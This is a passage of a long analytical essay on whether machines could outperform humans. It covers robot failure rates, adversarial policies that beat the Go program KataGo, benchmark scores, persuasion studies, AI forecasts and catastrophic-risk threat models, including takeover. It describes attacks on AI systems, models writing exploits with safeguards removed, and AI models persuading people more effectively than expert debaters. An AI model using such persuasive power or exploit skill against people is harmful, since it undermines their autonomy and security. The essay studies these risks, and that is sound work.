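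Adding protection to a system doesn't necessarily make it less fragile. According to *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in biology, new components that handle one kind of disturbance can create new weak points. For instance, the immune system protects people from infection, but it can also attack their joints. In *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found that large networks face a trade-off between robustness and performance, such as how well they transmit information over long distances. Their proof applies to networks with linear dynamics, in which effects are proportional to causes, so it may not hold for brains or robots.

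Human bodies cope well with the conditions people evolved in and badly with many others. A person exposed to a vacuum loses consciousness within about 15 seconds, and a body temperature five degrees above normal can be fatal. The space probe Voyager 1, by contrast, left Earth in 1977 and was still sending back data in 2025. When a memory chip failed in 2023, engineers about 24 billion kilometres away moved its contents to other parts of the memory.

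Bodies also wear out. An adult's risk of dying in a given year doubles roughly every eight years, and no doctor can stop this, while the owner of a vintage car can replace every part of it. In the 2022 exchange that Aaronson hosted, Pinker asked why a mechanical engineer would want to duplicate a human body "with all its fragility". He was arguing by analogy that copying human intelligence is pointless. But this is an odd argument for a sceptic about machine superiority to make, since he concedes that engineers might do better.

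### How long robots run

Engineers measure reliability by the mean time between failures, which is the total running time of a group of machines divided by the number of breakdowns. A figure of 50,000 hours doesn't mean a machine will last that long. If 1,000 machines each run for 100 hours and two of them break down, the mean time between failures is 50,000 hours, even though no machine ran for more than five days.

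Makers of fixed factory arms commonly advertise tens of thousands of hours between failures. Robots that move around outdoors have done far worse. In *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (2005), Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy combined ten studies of ground robots used by soldiers and rescue workers and found a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours. In one study, robots failed 35 times in 32 days. Those machines are now old, but the gap between them and factory arms illustrates how much a clean floor and a fixed task help.

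Companies have published much less about how often humanoids fail. The best-documented case is the Figure 02 robots that loaded metal parts at BMW. In *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, Figure AI reports "minimal hardware failures" in more than 1,250 hours but doesn't give the number of failures or replaced parts. The forearm, which fit three directions of movement into a small space, failed most often. Heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* adds that the forearm had problems with heat. Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist of its next model.

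Figure also aimed for shifts without human intervention, but Assembly Magazine noted that the company shared no data on how well it met its goals. BMW's press release, Torka's *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*, gives the same running time but not the number of breakdowns.

About a dozen Kuavo humanoids handle parts at the Chinese bearing maker ZhaoFeng. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* says their mean time between failures "met required standards" but doesn't give the figure. The robots produced 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours. At the reported 35 to 40 seconds per part, one robot would need 580 to 670 hours to load that many, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for the whole group. If so, the robots averaged less than 100 hours each in a year.

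Xiaomi tested a humanoid robot on fetching nuts for a car assembly line. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) reports that the robot's success rate rose from 90.2 percent in March 2026 to 98 percent in July, compared with about 99 percent for people. If the robot still takes 76 seconds per attempt, it makes 379 attempts in an eight-hour shift and fails nearly eight times, while a person would fail about four times in the same number of attempts. Xiaomi didn't disclose how often the robot needed servicing.

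| Humanoid | Reported running time | Reported success rate | Reported breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW | over 1,250 hours | target above 99%, result unpublished | "minimal", mostly in the forearm |
| Kuavo at ZhaoFeng | about 1,000 hours | above 98% | no figure |
| Xiaomi, fetching nuts | 3 hours in March, unpublished for July | 90.2%, later 98% | no figure |

A factory owner can't use these figures to predict how often a humanoid will break down. The figures do suggest that companies find it easier to publish successes than failures. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* observes that the industry has measured its progress by machines shipped, tasks demonstrated and hours logged. AgiBot has proposed counting only the hours in which robots work by themselves, adjusted for how much they get done. This would at least exclude time spent being repaired.

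Durability is a particular problem for moving parts. The robot maker Reflex wants its wires to withstand at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. A human heart beats that many times in about 200 days and nearly 3 billion times in a long life. It can last that long partly because its cells constantly replace their proteins.

But a robot's owner can replace a worn wire in an afternoon, whereas a broken leg takes months to heal and a lost one never grows back. UBTech's Walker S2 can even change its own batteries, though Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that a person has to swap its hands for different tasks. Human workers also miss time, and in 2024 British workers lost about 2 percent of their working hours to illness and injury. A robot that breaks down every week could lose a smaller share if each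 repair took less than an hour.

### Superhuman programs that lose to strange moves

Software doesn't wear out, but it can be brittle, meaning it fails suddenly when conditions differ slightly from those it was built or trained for. The clearest example comes from Go, the board game Russell used to introduce his account of general intelligence. Go programs have been far better than the best human players since 2017.

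In 2022, however, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a program they had trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, beat it in more than 97 percent of games. Their program was not good at Go and won by provoking KataGo into serious blunders that a competent human would avoid. The same strategy worked against other Go programs it had never played, and human experts could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, won 14 of 15 games without help from a computer.

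Carlson and Doyle's account fits this case well. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, so it became extremely good at answering the moves that strong players make. It had little experience of the strange positions its new opponent created, because sensible players don't create them.

KataGo's developer trained the program on the games it lost, but Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness remained. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, including repeated rounds of attack and retraining and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one, so the programs had learned to recognise particular examples of it without learning to counter it in general.

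This is troubling because Go should be an easy case, since the rules never change and a program can practise millions of games. KataGo would still beat any professional who played normally. But its weakness matters more the harder someone looks for it, so brittleness is more serious in a program that guards a bank than in one that recommends films.

Animals have exploitable weaknesses too. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size, even though its ancestors had thousands of generations to evolve a defence. People fall for optical illusions and confidence tricks. But an attacker can test a copy of a program millions of times in private, while a confidence trickster who fails too often becomes known as one.

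Robots in 2026 are brittle even when nobody is trying to defeat them. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, compares robots trained in simulation to a blind gymnast. Such robots perform a practised routine impressively until they meet an unexpected kerb or a small child, the Hindustan Times explains. At a pharmaceutical warehouse in China, Galbot had to train its robot separately on each new product, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). In TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime*, Omdia analyst Lian Jye Su says that when humanoids face complex tasks they weren't well trained for, "the system falls apart rapidly".

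Fast retraining works better against these accidental failures than against deliberate attacks, because a kerb doesn't change in response to what the robot has learned. Failures of Xiaomi's robot fell to about a fifth of their earlier level in four months, and the company can copy the improved software to every robot of the same design.

### When every copy has the same fault

Being able to copy software exactly is one of its main advantages, but every copy has the same mistakes. Von Neumann's majority vote works only if the components fail independently. Three identical programs given the same input will usually make the same error, so voting doesn't correct it. Three copies of KataGo, for example, would lose to the same strange moves as one.

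Even a small overlap makes breakdowns much more likely. In the machine with 1,000 parts and 1,000 spares, suppose one failure in a hundred has a cause that destroys a part and its spare together, such as a flaw in the batch. The chance of a breakdown in any given hour rises from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. No ordinary human illness could disable that many people in the same hour. Human bodies vary, especially in the genes that help the immune system recognise germs, so a disease that kills one person may spare another. Cloned crops lack this protection. A fungus wiped out most commercial plantations of the Gros Michel banana by the 1960s, and a related strain now threatens its replacement, the Cavendish.

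Engineers can copy the remedy by varying their designs. Airbus equips its airliners with flight-control computers of more than one design, running software written by separate teams. But variety helps less than one might hope. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote a program to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because different people found the same parts of the problem difficult. AI models that learn from similar text may also fail in similar ways, even when rival companies train them.

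Copies also make faults easier to correct. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, whereas doctors have no comparable way to correct a faulty gene in everyone who carries it. But many of the crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to restart them one at a time. The safest arrangement is to update a few machines first and keep a working older version of the program. This has few drawbacks besides delay, and it provides a backup that a hospital with only one surgeon lacks.

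### Could machines maintain themselves?

All these replies depend on a supply of spare parts, and the factories that make them depend on mines, refineries and shipping. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, and each machine contains more than 100,000 parts.

Both accidents and politics can interrupt these supplies. Chinese manufacturers shipped 95 percent of the world's humanoids in 2025, according to a Bank of America estimate in Khaleej Times' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026). In July 2026 the American government banned imports of new Chinese models.

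People depend on supply chains too, and most cities would run out of food within weeks without deliveries. But small groups of people have lived for hundreds of thousands of years on what they could find, grow and make, and raised children to replace themselves. No group of machines has done anything comparable.

Von Neumann saw no obstacle in principle to a machine building another as complex as itself. Organisms already have offspring as complex as they are, though it may seem natural that a machine could build only simpler things. He described a machine with three components: a builder that can follow any set of instructions, a copier that duplicates instructions, and a controller. The controller has the builder make a new machine, then has the copier duplicate the instructions and put them inside it. If the instructions describe all three components, the new machine can reproduce in the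 same way. However, von Neumann assumed a ready supply of finished parts, which a real machine economy would have to produce.

Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that a robot will be able to assemble others like itself in less than two years. Even if he is right, assembly is only the last step. A group of robots can sustain itself only if

m + C/L < 1

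where m is the hours of repair work needed for each hour a robot runs, C is the hours of robot work needed to build a replacement, from the mine onwards, and L is the number of hours a robot lasts. Whatever is left over is available for other work.

Prices allow a rough estimate of C. The average Unitree humanoid cost 166,400 yuan in 2025. If all of that money ultimately went to labour at 40 yuan an hour, it would buy 4,160 hours of human work. UBTech says its Walker S2 is 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, so robots working at the higher rate would need 8,320 hours to do the same work. Reflex's wires would last about 11,000 hours if they met their target and bent once every two seconds. If the whole robot lasted that long, it would spend about three quarters of its working life (8,320/11,000) doing the work needed to replace itself, leaving a quarter for repairs and everything else.

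Part of the price is profit, which makes the 8,320-hour estimate too high, but today's robots couldn't do most of the necessary jobs at any speed, which makes it far too low. Even so, the calculation shows that speed and durability would have to improve. A robot that worked as fast as a person and lasted 50,000 hours would need only 8 percent of its life to pay for its successor. Engineers already want faster and more durable robots for ordinary commercial reasons, so the calculation gives no reason to expect a permanent barrier.

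The range of jobs is a harder problem than the number of hours. In 1980 a NASA study sketched a factory on the Moon that would start with about 100 tonnes of machinery and build copies of itself from lunar soil. Some parts that are hard to make, such as microchips, could still come from Earth. Even machines that made 99 percent of what they needed would eventually stop without the other 1 percent. Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty*, summarising an article in The Economist, suggests that people may still have work supervising and repairing robots after robots have taken over many physical jobs. As long as people do that work, machines can be useful without being self-sufficient, but without people they could keep running no longer than their spare parts lasted.

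## Which tasks do machines already do better, and what do experts expect?

A machine can outperform people at a job even if it still needs people to repair it, but its performance depends on the job. In 2026, one AI model solved nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems, but the best AI system on a test of ordinary freelance projects failed about five out of six.

### Problems with a checkable answer

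FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from professional mathematicians. A specialist may need days to solve one, but each has a definite answer that a program can check. When the set came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, an article by the Chinese technology site QbitAI. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

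The two scores come from slightly different tests, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. Errors in the answer key lower everyone's score, but they explain little of the rise, because even if two fifths of the original answers had been wrong, a perfect solver would still have scored about 60 percent.

Each problem's author can solve it, but probably nobody could solve the whole set. In 2025 Epoch gave eight teams of mathematicians and strong students four and a half hours for 23 FrontierMath problems, most of them easier than Tier 4. The average team solved 19 percent, and the teams together solved 35 percent. GPT-6 Astra is therefore almost certainly better than any individual mathematician at this kind of test. Research also involves deciding which problems are worth solving, which the test doesn't measure.

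The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how well a system copes with something new. Its small games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game. The scoring penalises systems that need many more moves than people do. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July.

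*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The scores differ because they came from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the game. A harness shows the model each new screen, sends its move to the game, and manages the record of earlier moves. That record can grow too long for the model to use, and a model that loses what it learned earlier has to learn it again. The foundation's standard harness is the same for every company's models. The other harness used features that OpenAI designed for managing a long record.

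The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models. The higher score may be fairer for comparing machines with people, since people also use their own ways of remembering things, but only if the harness supplies memory and no hints about the games.

Two tests that sound alike can also give very different results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which both measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Without its usual safeguards, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5 and 30.3 percent. OpenAI also mentions the concern that the models' training data may have included old flaws like these, which would make the scores too high.

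A program can check the results of all these tests, and developers can use the same kind of checking to train a model on huge numbers of practice problems. This may be why models do so well on the tests. Go programs had the same advantage, but they still lose to strange moves that a competent human would answer easily.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. Models generally fail more often on longer tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent success.

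| Model | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction two months later lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. The hours are how long the tasks take humans, so a model with a 16-hour horizon might finish a 16-hour task in one hour or fail at it in ten minutes.

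Half is a poor success rate for most employers, so METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon. For Mythos Preview this is 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The two figures together give a rough idea of how quickly reliability falls. METR's curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50 percent horizon, and k sets how steep the curve is. If h is 16 hours and p is 80 percent at 3.1 hours, k is about 0.84. On that curve, the model would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person about four minutes. This is an extrapolation, and a few badly written short tasks could spoil it, but it helps to explain why people still check the work of a model that can sometimes do two days of it.

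METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and few of its tasks take people more than 16 hours. Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive, because someone with the right skills has to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes. The 16-hour limit therefore comes from the test, and the "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview could mean 17 hours or 100.

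A time horizon is also only useful where longer tasks are harder for machines. That holds for programming, but the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, found that across a broad set of freelance projects, models were no more likely to fail at the ones that had taken people longer. They couldn't reliably transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

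### Two tests of paid work

The results of two tests of paid work seem to contradict each other. In February 2026, the best model matched or beat professionals on 74 percent of the tasks in GDPval, but the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4 percent.

For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. One task is to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim from two investigators' notes. Other experts then compared an AI model's work with a professional's and chose the better one or called a tie.

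GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 percent consisted of 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties. If two equally good professionals tied 14 percent of the time, each would win or tie 57 percent of the comparisons, so the model did clearly better than an equally good professional would have.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do, such as making a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations, or arranging *Singing in the Rain* for particular instruments. A project counts as automated if human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the two tests with a third, APEX-Agents.

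| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 480, from banking, consulting and law | 240 freelance projects |
| Who devised them | Experts | Experts, who made them hard for AI | Paying clients |
| Usual result | Documents and spreadsheets | Short written answers | Design, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
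| Who judges | Human experts | An AI with a checklist | Human evaluators |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length can't explain the gap, since the shortest tasks have the middle score. Brand and Burnham point to the type of output. Models are generally weaker with images, video and sound than with text, and many freelance projects need professional design software that an AI may operate badly or not have at all. For instance, Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux computers the models used, so they had to use a free alternative. The APEX-Agents tasks call for written output, but the model has to find what it needs among irrelevant files and half-finished projects, whereas in GDPval someone has already collected the right material.

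GDPval is easier than the jobs it represents because its tasks come with tidy materials. OpenAI acknowledges that the model gets only one attempt at each task and doesn't have to work out the situation or improve a draft after criticism. In the real job, for example, an account manager has to find out what the customer wants before writing the quotation. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to lead professionals to delegate more and spend more of their time checking, as programmers already do, but they don't expect whole jobs to disappear.

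The Remote Labor Index has the same limit, because its freelance projects also come with a clear brief. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that scores on the index have risen quickly.

| Model | Projects automated | Out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
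| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Some of the rise comes from better conditions. The newer models had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised their work before they submitted it. With only 240 projects, luck could also move the top score by four or five points. Another freelancer of equal skill would presumably match or beat the original work at least half the time, so machines are closer to human performance than they appear when 15.8 percent is compared with 100 percent.

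Price matters as well as quality. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. If it always spent that much, each acceptable result would cost about $950 ($150 divided by its 15.8 percent success rate), whereas the clients had paid freelancers an average of $600. The true cost is lower because most projects didn't reach the limit. But the client would also need someone to pick out the good results, which is difficult. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. When the Center for AI Safety used an AI as the judge, it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did.

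That result is a reason for caution about scores that don't come from human judges. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's own version of GDPval. The points work like chess ratings, so judges would prefer Sol's work about 56 percent of the time. Astra took only 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have stopped too early. On another test, of reasoning about professional documents, Astra met every requirement in 31 percent of its attempts, compared with 27 percent for Sol. Although Astra had solved nearly all of FrontierMath, it was only slightly better than Sol at one kind of office work and apparently worse at another.

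All of this is work at a computer. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), robots still struggle in places that aren't set up for them, though self-driving cars are a notable exception.

### A prediction about human ceilings

If people are already close to the best possible performance at some task, no machine can be much better at it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied this idea to two tasks that often appear in warnings about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They applied the prediction "particularly" to teams of people, "especially if augmented with simple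 automated tools".

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what limits forecasters and persuaders is chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove. Machines win at chess because people calculate slowly. The two think that few other real-world tasks require fast calculation, and that people can build narrow tools for those that do.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how close people are to the upper limit of persuasiveness. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters helped choose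 the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters received eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They began to use more facts, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI average.

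The debaters took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI models sent 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human length and speed, they did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Across all the groups, persuasiveness closely followed the number of checkable claims in a conversation, which was about 37 for unrestricted AI and 12 for restricted AI. Whether the claims were true made little difference. The models' whole lead therefore came from speed, not better word choice, although Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that speed seldom matters outside games like chess.

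Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test the exact prediction, however, because people can agree with a policy without giving anything up. In their closest test, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to an earlier test of this kind, with a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity voluntarily. By their standard, a £1 gift is hardly an act against one's own interest. The study didn't test whether participants could be persuaded to do something more clearly against their interest, such as handing over a password.

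When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had disappeared. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The debaters had also worked alone, without the team or the simple tools that Narayanan and Kapoor specified. Participants couldn't paste in prepared text, which might have helped a slow typist. The study makes it hard to believe that trained people are near the limit of persuasion by text, but it doesn't settle the prediction about self-interest.

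The prediction about forecasting has held up better so far. In ForecastBench, a continuing test described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, models and people estimate the probability of future events. Their Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. In the autumn of 2025, superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081, and the best model scored 0.101. The models had already passed the general public, and if the trend at the time continued, they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

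One reader objected that comparing a single model with the median of many superforecasters was unfair, because combining forecasts cancels out individual errors. But the comparison is the right one for judging this prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about teams.

In February 2026 the institute published a survey that asked superforecasters when AI would beat ForecastBench. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the summary made the superforecasters sound more confident in AI than the full report did. It argues that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters working with AI. That may well be true, but it would make the prediction nearly impossible to refute, because a team that can consult the best model should do at least as well as the model, if only by copying its answer.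 "Simple automated tools" presumably means something less than access to the best model.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, treats the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or about to be. Given the trend in forecasting, it is reasonable to guess that the first prediction will soon be falsified, but the trend could flatten as it approaches the limit set by chance, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

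### Every task or every job

The best-known forecasts of machines outperforming humans at all tasks come from AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines high-level machine intelligence as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The definition settles several ambiguities in the word "superior", because it covers all other tasks, including physical ones, compares machines with workers, and takes price into account.

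In 2022 the researchers' combined forecast was a 50 percent chance of such machines existing by about 2060. In the 2023 survey it was a 50 percent chance by 2047 and a 10 percent chance by 2027. Both forecasts assume that nothing disrupts scientific progress.

AI Impacts asked other researchers in its surveys about full automation of labour, which it defines as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 their combined forecast was a 50 percent chance of reaching that point by 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 forecast for machines outperforming people at every task.

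The two dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Researchers got one question or the other at random, so differences of opinion between the two groups are unlikely to explain the 69-year gap.

The questions probably make people think about different things. "Every task" may suggest a list of separate skills, many of which machines have already learned, while "every occupation" suggests a nurse or a plumber dealing with unexpected problems all day. The survey also asked the second group about particular jobs first, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated. They may have considered laws and customers' preferences too, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. If so, 2116 is partly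 a forecast of adoption. Or the first group may have forgotten the hardest tasks, in which case 2047 is earlier than they would have said if they had remembered them.

Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecasts. Some researchers gave the year in which they expected a 50 percent chance, and others gave the chance by a fixed year, such as 20 years from now. The two versions should logically produce the same forecasts, but fixed years tend to produce later ones. AI Impacts combines both kinds of answer, so its median depends partly on how many people saw each version.

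In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The institute defined this as a commercial system that does better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

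| Who answered | What machines must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Non-physical work, as defined above | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Visitors to an online survey, 2025 | Every cognitive task, better | 2030 |

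The panel's dates are earlier than they would be without the condition "if before 2100." The median expert gave only an 80 percent chance that it would happen this century, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8). The experts put the conditional chance at 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, which puts the overall 50 percent date at roughly 2057. This date is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers.

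The panel's definition is far easier to meet than the one from AI Impacts in that it excludes robots and allows machines to cost five times as much as people. It is harder in that it requires a product on the market that beats top professionals. One would still expect machines to surpass people at office work well before all work, but the panel's date is later than the researchers' 2047. The wording may not be the only reason, because the panel also includes economists, policy researchers and others outside AI laboratories, and the two surveys were about two and a half years apart.

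The forecast in the last row of the table also comes from a different group of people. Anyone could take the survey in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and people who expect rapid change are probably more likely to do so. The survey's definition left out physical tasks and cost. As a group, the respondents had been about right on AI test scores in 2025, which is some reason to trust their forecasts for the next year or two, but much less reason to trust their forecasts for 2030.

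Asking people to predict what others will say creates another problem. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of members would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress, and reported the answers as if they were probabilities. But someone who is certain that 30 percent of the panel will pick the fastest description doesn't think it has a 30 percent chance of being the most popular choice. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question about general intelligence avoids that mistake, but it is still about when the panel will agree, which could be years after the machines arrive.

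### How far to trust the dates

A forecast that shifts by 69 years depending on how the question is worded can't show whether to expect machines to surpass humans across the board in 2050 or in 2100. Most respondents have probably never worked out a date before, so they produce one from whatever examples the question brings to mind. Averaging thousands of answers removes individual quirks, but not an error that the question causes in everyone.

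Changes in the forecasts over time are somewhat more reliable, because the wording of the questions stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The shift is evidence that researchers had been surprised, though they may have overreacted.

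Recent short-term forecasts have mostly been too cautious. In the spring of 2026 the institute asked its panel for the longest 80 percent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at that point was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. The same experts expected an 8-hour horizon by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, estimates that this horizon doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would grow from 3.1 hours to 8 in about six months.

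The experts were too cautious about software tasks with a clear result, where models have improved fastest, but that doesn't justify subtracting a few decades from every date. Their dates for general intelligence require machines to do well in every occupation, so they depend on the occupations where progress is slowest. A forecaster could be wrong about programming by years and still be right that machines won't do well in some other profession until 2050.

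## Do catastrophic-risk arguments need machines to be better at most things?

Forecasters disagree by decades about when machines will be able to do every job, but only some warnings of catastrophe depend on that date. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies several million deaths, or severe disruption of the world's social and political order, as a catastrophe. A program with a single dangerous skill might help someone cause that much harm, but permanently replacing humanity would take machines that can also mine, build and repair.

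| Threat model | What machines must be able to do | Where they can still be worse than people |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | One dangerous task, better than the attacker could do it alone | Everything else |
| Accident | Nothing special, as long as people rely on them | Everything, including the task they were given |
| Takeover by numbers | Most computer work, about as well as a skilled person | Physical work, at least at first |
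| Gradual disempowerment | Nearly every job, more cheaply than people | Quality, if buyers accept it |
| Lasting replacement | Every job needed to run and rebuild industry | Anything industry doesn't need |

### One dangerous skill

In Chin's simplest case, a malicious person uses dangerous knowledge from an AI model to develop a weapon of mass destruction, which kills or injures a great many people. The model doesn't need goals of its own or any skill at driving, cooking or politics. It doesn't need to outdo the best human experts either, because it is useful to an attacker once it can supply knowledge he lacks. This is a much lower standard than any in the surveys of AI researchers.

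The attacker still has to do whatever the model can't. If the model only gives advice, the attacker needs the skill and equipment to act on it, and many people would fail at that step. Misuse is easier when the whole job happens on a computer. Without its safeguards, OpenAI's Astra can already turn many known software flaws into attacks.

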